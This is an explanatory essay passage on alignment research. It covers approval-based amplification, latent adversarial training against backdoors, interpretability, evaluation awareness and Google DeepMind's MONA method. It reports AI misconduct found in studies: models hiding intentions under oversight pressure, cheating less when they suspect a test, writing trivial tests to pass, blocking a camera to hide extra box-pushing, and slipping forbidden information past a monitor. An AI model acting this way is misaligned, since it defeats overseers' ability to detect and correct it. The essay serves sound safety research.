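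Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the check only has to work *before* M becomes deceptive. Until then, M is not trying to trick anyone, and the training algorithm is only exploiting quirks in the check. He considered this an ordinary overfitting problem that researchers could probably solve, especially if the check was for something as simple as myopia.

This answer is less convincing for approval-based amplification, because approval rewards M from the first round for concealing flaws, long before M has any plan to defect. The problem also seems to occur in practice, since Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that too much training pressure against signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving.

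### Attacking the model from the inside

Adam Jermyn proposed a more mechanical version of the idea in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022). An adversary called the Surgeon changes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) while the model processes a harmless input. The Surgeon looks for changes that make the output as bad as possible, and training then teaches the model to behave well despite them. If M contains a switch that the factors of RSA-2048 would flip, the Surgeon can try to flip it directly without knowing the factors.

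Without limits, the Surgeon could make any model say "kill" by altering the last layer, so Jermyn suggested keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and restricting the size of each change. A commenter replied that these limits might also protect the trigger. If the trigger fires only when one activation becomes very large, a Surgeon limited to small changes would have to alter the activations that feed into it, which could be as hard as factoring the number. Others worried that training would favour internals that the Surgeon can't interpret, and Jermyn conceded that this could happen. He thought the method had to begin before the model learned to deceive.

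Two papers from 2024 applied the method to language models. Casper and colleagues used it against failures that the developers had not foreseen. Sheshadri and colleagues used it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and to remove planted backdoors without knowing their triggers. The backdoor experiments are the closest to Christiano's example, but the researchers had planted the bad behaviour, and the models were not acting to preserve it.

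Later work has mostly tried to reduce the resources that latent adversarial training needs and widen the range of behaviour it covers. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that the method needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Its variant trains on abstract personality traits instead of specific harms, and reaches comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers an alternative that needs fewer resources than updating all of a model's parameters. The most recent of these papers, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), argues that earlier methods are fundamentally limited because they train against a narrow range of behaviour. It broadens that range by no longer aiming the attacks at fixed target responses.

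These results suggest that training against attacks on internal states can be a practical way to make models more robust. They provide much less evidence that it can prevent deceptive alignment. Developers can usually recognize a harmful reply to a jailbreak, whereas the overseer in Hubinger's proposal has to anticipate unacceptable behaviour that nobody has specified. None of these methods uses an amplified overseer to do that. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that even for current models, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) regularly misses failures before deployment.

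### How well can anyone see inside a model?

Hubinger's critical condition requires transparency tools good enough to make an overseer confident, but the field has moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

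Such tools are increasingly needed because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. An overseer who only reads M's answers and explanations would miss more and more of what M is doing.

Current models also often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The results show that tools can detect some suspicions that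 a model may not express, but not that Mythos 5.2 is deceptively aligned, since a model can notice a test without having a hidden goal.

A small outside experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment. But if an overseer had used the runs with that line to estimate the second probability in Hubinger's penalty, the estimate would have been about five times too low for the runs without it.

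## Would the method be affordable to train and capable enough to use?

Approval-based amplification needs a great deal of human judgement because Amp(M) has to both score M's answers and inspect M. A developer could still afford this if M learned quickly from the scores, and might choose the method over training by imitation if the resulting model could do things that a model trained by imitation could not. Hubinger sees reasons for and against both possibilities and doesn't settle either.

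### How much does a score teach?

The method might be cheaper to train if judging behaviour is usually easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't write a maintenance schedule may still notice that a schedule takes both pumps out of service in the same week. Similarly, H could give useful feedback on answers that H couldn't have written. Hubinger thinks M might therefore learn more from approval than from imitation, where M's only feedback is a simple automatic measure of how far its answer is from Amp(M)'s.

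One reader objected that a score contains far less information than an answer. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, while a 300-word answer gives M something to copy at every word. Hubinger replied that evaluation is often the richer signal, citing the advantage of reinforcement learning over copying recorded behaviour. Both may be partly right. A score reflects quality, while much of what M copies from an answer is only phrasing. But M has to work out which part of its own answer earned the score.

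Hubinger notes that a powerful language model could compute the automatic measure, and such a model could presumably recognise that two differently worded answers recommend the same repair. The training algorithm could also calculate directly how to change M's parameters to bring the answers closer together, whereas with a human score it has to try out answers and see which score well.

Imitation is also a fairly strong alternative to approval training. Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. He warns that ordinary reinforcement learning can take a lot of resources because the learner must keep generating new behaviour and learns little from each example. Approval training is probably inefficient in some of the same ways, since scores for M's old answers become less useful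 as M changes.

The oversight check could cost even more. Relaxed adversarial training may need much more oversight in total than occasional inspections, but it also trains M to pass the check, which could make a successful run more likely. Training M for approval may make success less likely, because if M obscures its internals to hide how it wins approval, Amp(M) will rarely become confident that M is safe. If only one run in ten produced a model that passed, a developer would pay for ten runs, on average, to get one usable model.

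Christiano reportedly worried that M can't imitate an overseer far more capable than itself, which is a reason to accept some of these drawbacks. The participant who reported this worry suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, making the lessons harder until the model stopped learning and then easing off, but got no reply on that point. Christiano and the research organisation Ought had by then moved from imitation to approval. Saunders also gave a practical reason, that approval made experiments with human participants easier to run.

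### Better ideas, or only better-sounding ones

A model trained by imitation is at best about as capable as HCH, the tree of humans it learns to approximate. Imitation will fail on hard problems if they need insights that no tree of humans can reproduce by splitting up the work. An approval-maximizing M could propose ideas that no human would have had, and H would only need to recognise that they are good. But M could also propose bad ideas that H finds convincing. Hubinger concludes that the approval-trained system could be either more or less capable than HCH.

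He adds that it matters how soon bad advice fails. If M recommends a bearing that breaks within a month, the operators will notice and the developer will learn that approval is misleading. But if M recommends a pipe lining that corrodes after twenty years, the method may look excellent for most of that time. A comparison made soon after training could therefore favour approval over imitation even if approval had produced worse advice.

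The maxim about judging is most plausible when an answer itself contains the evidence of its quality, as a worked calculation does, and less so when the evidence lies in the answer's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored the move when AlphaGo played it would probably have given it a low score.

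### Who should predict the consequences?

Ngo's 2020 case against myopic training centred on this difficulty. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent learns which of its actions led to it. AlphaGo's trainers needed little more than a rule for who had won. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its trainers had needed to understand the advantages of each move before it could learn that move.

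Suppose M writes an email to the company that supplies the pumps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, H can wait for the reply and reward M if the price falls. Under approval training, H has to estimate the email's value before the company replies, so H must predict consequences that M could otherwise have discovered by itself.

Ngo doubted that this extra work makes the agent any safer, given his conversion of approval into an ordinary reward that favours the same actions. The conversion follows from the definition of Q(s, a), the largest total reward that a farsighted agent can obtain after taking action a in situation s:

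Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Putting the overseer's approval V in place of Q and solving for R gives Ngo's formula:

R(s, a) = V(s, a) − γ max V(s′, a′).

The earlier example covered only the order for spare bearings. Suppose M has two actions left and could repaint the pump house first, which H would give 4 points. The best action after that would get 10 points, because the bearings would be urgent by then. γ is still 0.9.

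| First action | Approval | Best approval afterwards | Converted reward | Total for a farsighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order bearings | 8 | 5 | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 |
| Repaint | 4 | 10 | 4 − 9 = −5 | −5 + 9 = 4 |

With the subtraction, the totals match the original approvals, so the farsighted agent orders the bearings. Without it, the agent would add up the raw approvals, getting 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 for ordering and 4 + 9 = 13 for repainting, and would put off the order to earn more approval for the rescue.

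The conversion alone doesn't reduce the resources needed for training. Ngo and Rohin Shah agreed that it slows learning, because the agent has to work out again which actions deserve credit. Ngo expected the gain to come from letting the overseer add further rewards when later events show that an earlier judgement was wrong. For instance, H could judge a speech after hearing the audience's response. H could then put less effort into each judgement. Ngo expected judging to use far more resources than any other part of amplification.

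### Shah's defence of approval

Shah agreed that myopic training probably doesn't produce myopic cognition. He also accepted that approval would be a significant handicap if humans could specify rewards correctly, but he thought they couldn't. Someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, since we can't wait a hundred years to score an action, and we can't yet trust the agent to do it by our standards.

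His main argument was that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophic action optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing agent whose reward led it to drive in circles, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves whatever should lead to more berries, then gaining power will often earn approval too. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor who noticed this could penalize it just as well with an ordinary reward.

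Shah's argument is convincing for blatant misbehaviour, which people can usually recognise without knowing how it will end. It is weaker for a plan that looks harmless at every step, and optimizing for approval will tend to find such plans if they exist.

The two also disagreed about how capable the overseer would be. Ngo thought it would have to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. Shah answered that amplification is meant to produce such an overseer. H with M's help should stay ahead of M alone, so M could become superhuman without surpassing its overseer. The developer would still want M because M is faster than the overseer. Shah conceded that if the agent did surpass its overseer, myopic training might be little better than ordinary training. Ngo left the question open, saying the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

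Shah suggested making training more efficient by letting the overseer watch a whole sequence of actions and then score each one. Ngo objected that this brings back the incentive to manipulate. If the first nine actions deceive the overseer into thinking the tenth result is wonderful, the overseer will score all nine higher. He later called the arrangement "semi-myopia" and accepted that it would make training more competitive, but with more opportunity for manipulation. Shah thought a fair comparison should give the overseer the same information under both methods.

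Ngo doubted that even pure prediction would be safe. An agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time might plan a book full of propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph well, the supervisor would have to predict the rest, and may be influenced by the propaganda it predicts. A supervisor that made only vague predictions would escape this influence but might be unable to train useful skills. Building a rocket, for example, requires choosing particular nuts and bolts months ahead, and Ngo thought engineering generally depends more on exact details than persuasion does.

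### Testing one-step training

Shah was later the senior author of the paper on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Google DeepMind's one-step training method. Neither the paper's experiments nor a later extension used an overseer amplified by the model being trained, so they test the myopic scoring but not Shah's argument about amplification.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result that supports approval over imitation. Suppose an action's score is its immediate reward plus the reward an expert would go on to earn from there. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, because it can always copy the expert and it gains whenever another action scores higher. This makes precise the idea that judging actions can lead to better performance than demonstrating them, but it assumes accurate forecasts of what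 the expert would earn.

In the experiment where a model wrote tests and then a program to pass them, the researchers told a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. A frozen copy of Gemini graded whether the model's ten tests were valid and correct, but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores.

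After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned higher training scores than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests, so MONA was the more capable method here.

The Camera Dropbox experiment, on a four-by-four grid, is simpler. An agent gets one point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other in undetected, and then push in the first as well. Ten extra steps would lose it only 0.1 points, so blocking the camera earns a higher score. Agents that optimized over many steps learned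 to do this. The MONA agent, which received forecasts based on the intended behaviour, pushed in one box. In another run, which started with an agent that always cheated, MONA training removed the cheating.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. As the errors grew, agents had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, but some setting still gave good performance without cheating. Without forecasts, the fully myopic agent did not learn the task. Random errors are a fairly mild test, because an agent pushing boxes cannot write an argument that creates new errors in its favour.

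In a third experiment with simulated loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to pass on forbidden information without a monitor detecting it, and MONA did not. But the cheating returned when the researchers replaced the forecast with the result a frozen model achieved by finishing the task. The agent learned to write a first step that steered the frozen model. This supports Ngo's warning about judging after the outcome, though Ngo had imagined a deceived supervisor rather than a manipulated model.

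Farquhar and colleagues order ways of giving approval from most to least cautious. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less cautious one predicts how useful a step will be to the agent, or uses a stronger predictor to do so. The least cautious waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Amp(M) resembles an overseer with a stronger predictor. They warn that such a predictor may correctly forecast a high reward without revealing that the agent will get it by cheating, and in Amp(M) the predictor is the same model that would benefit.

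MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The researchers suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. In approval-based amplification, a step is a whole answer, so a five-year maintenance plan might be too large to judge with one score. Smaller steps would be easier to check, but would require more judgements from an overseer who is already expensive.

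In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems. They expected an agent trained this way to earn less reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, and to have great difficulty finding anything like AlphaGo's Move 37. They recommended better monitoring first, as long as the possible harm was limited and developers could still detect and fix most cheating. They thought MONA might become worth the lost reward once developers could no longer catch and fix most cheating, or earlier where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable.

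*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the forecasts no longer come from a perfect overseer. In Google DeepMind's released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the contrast in the original data but don't come from a new full-scale training run.

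For a small pilot, Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with two simple classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the difference between them served as approval. The best calibrated version produced no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. The agent may have needed more training, or the classifiers may have been too weak to train it. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the pilot can't show whether learned approval would remain safe in a competent agent.
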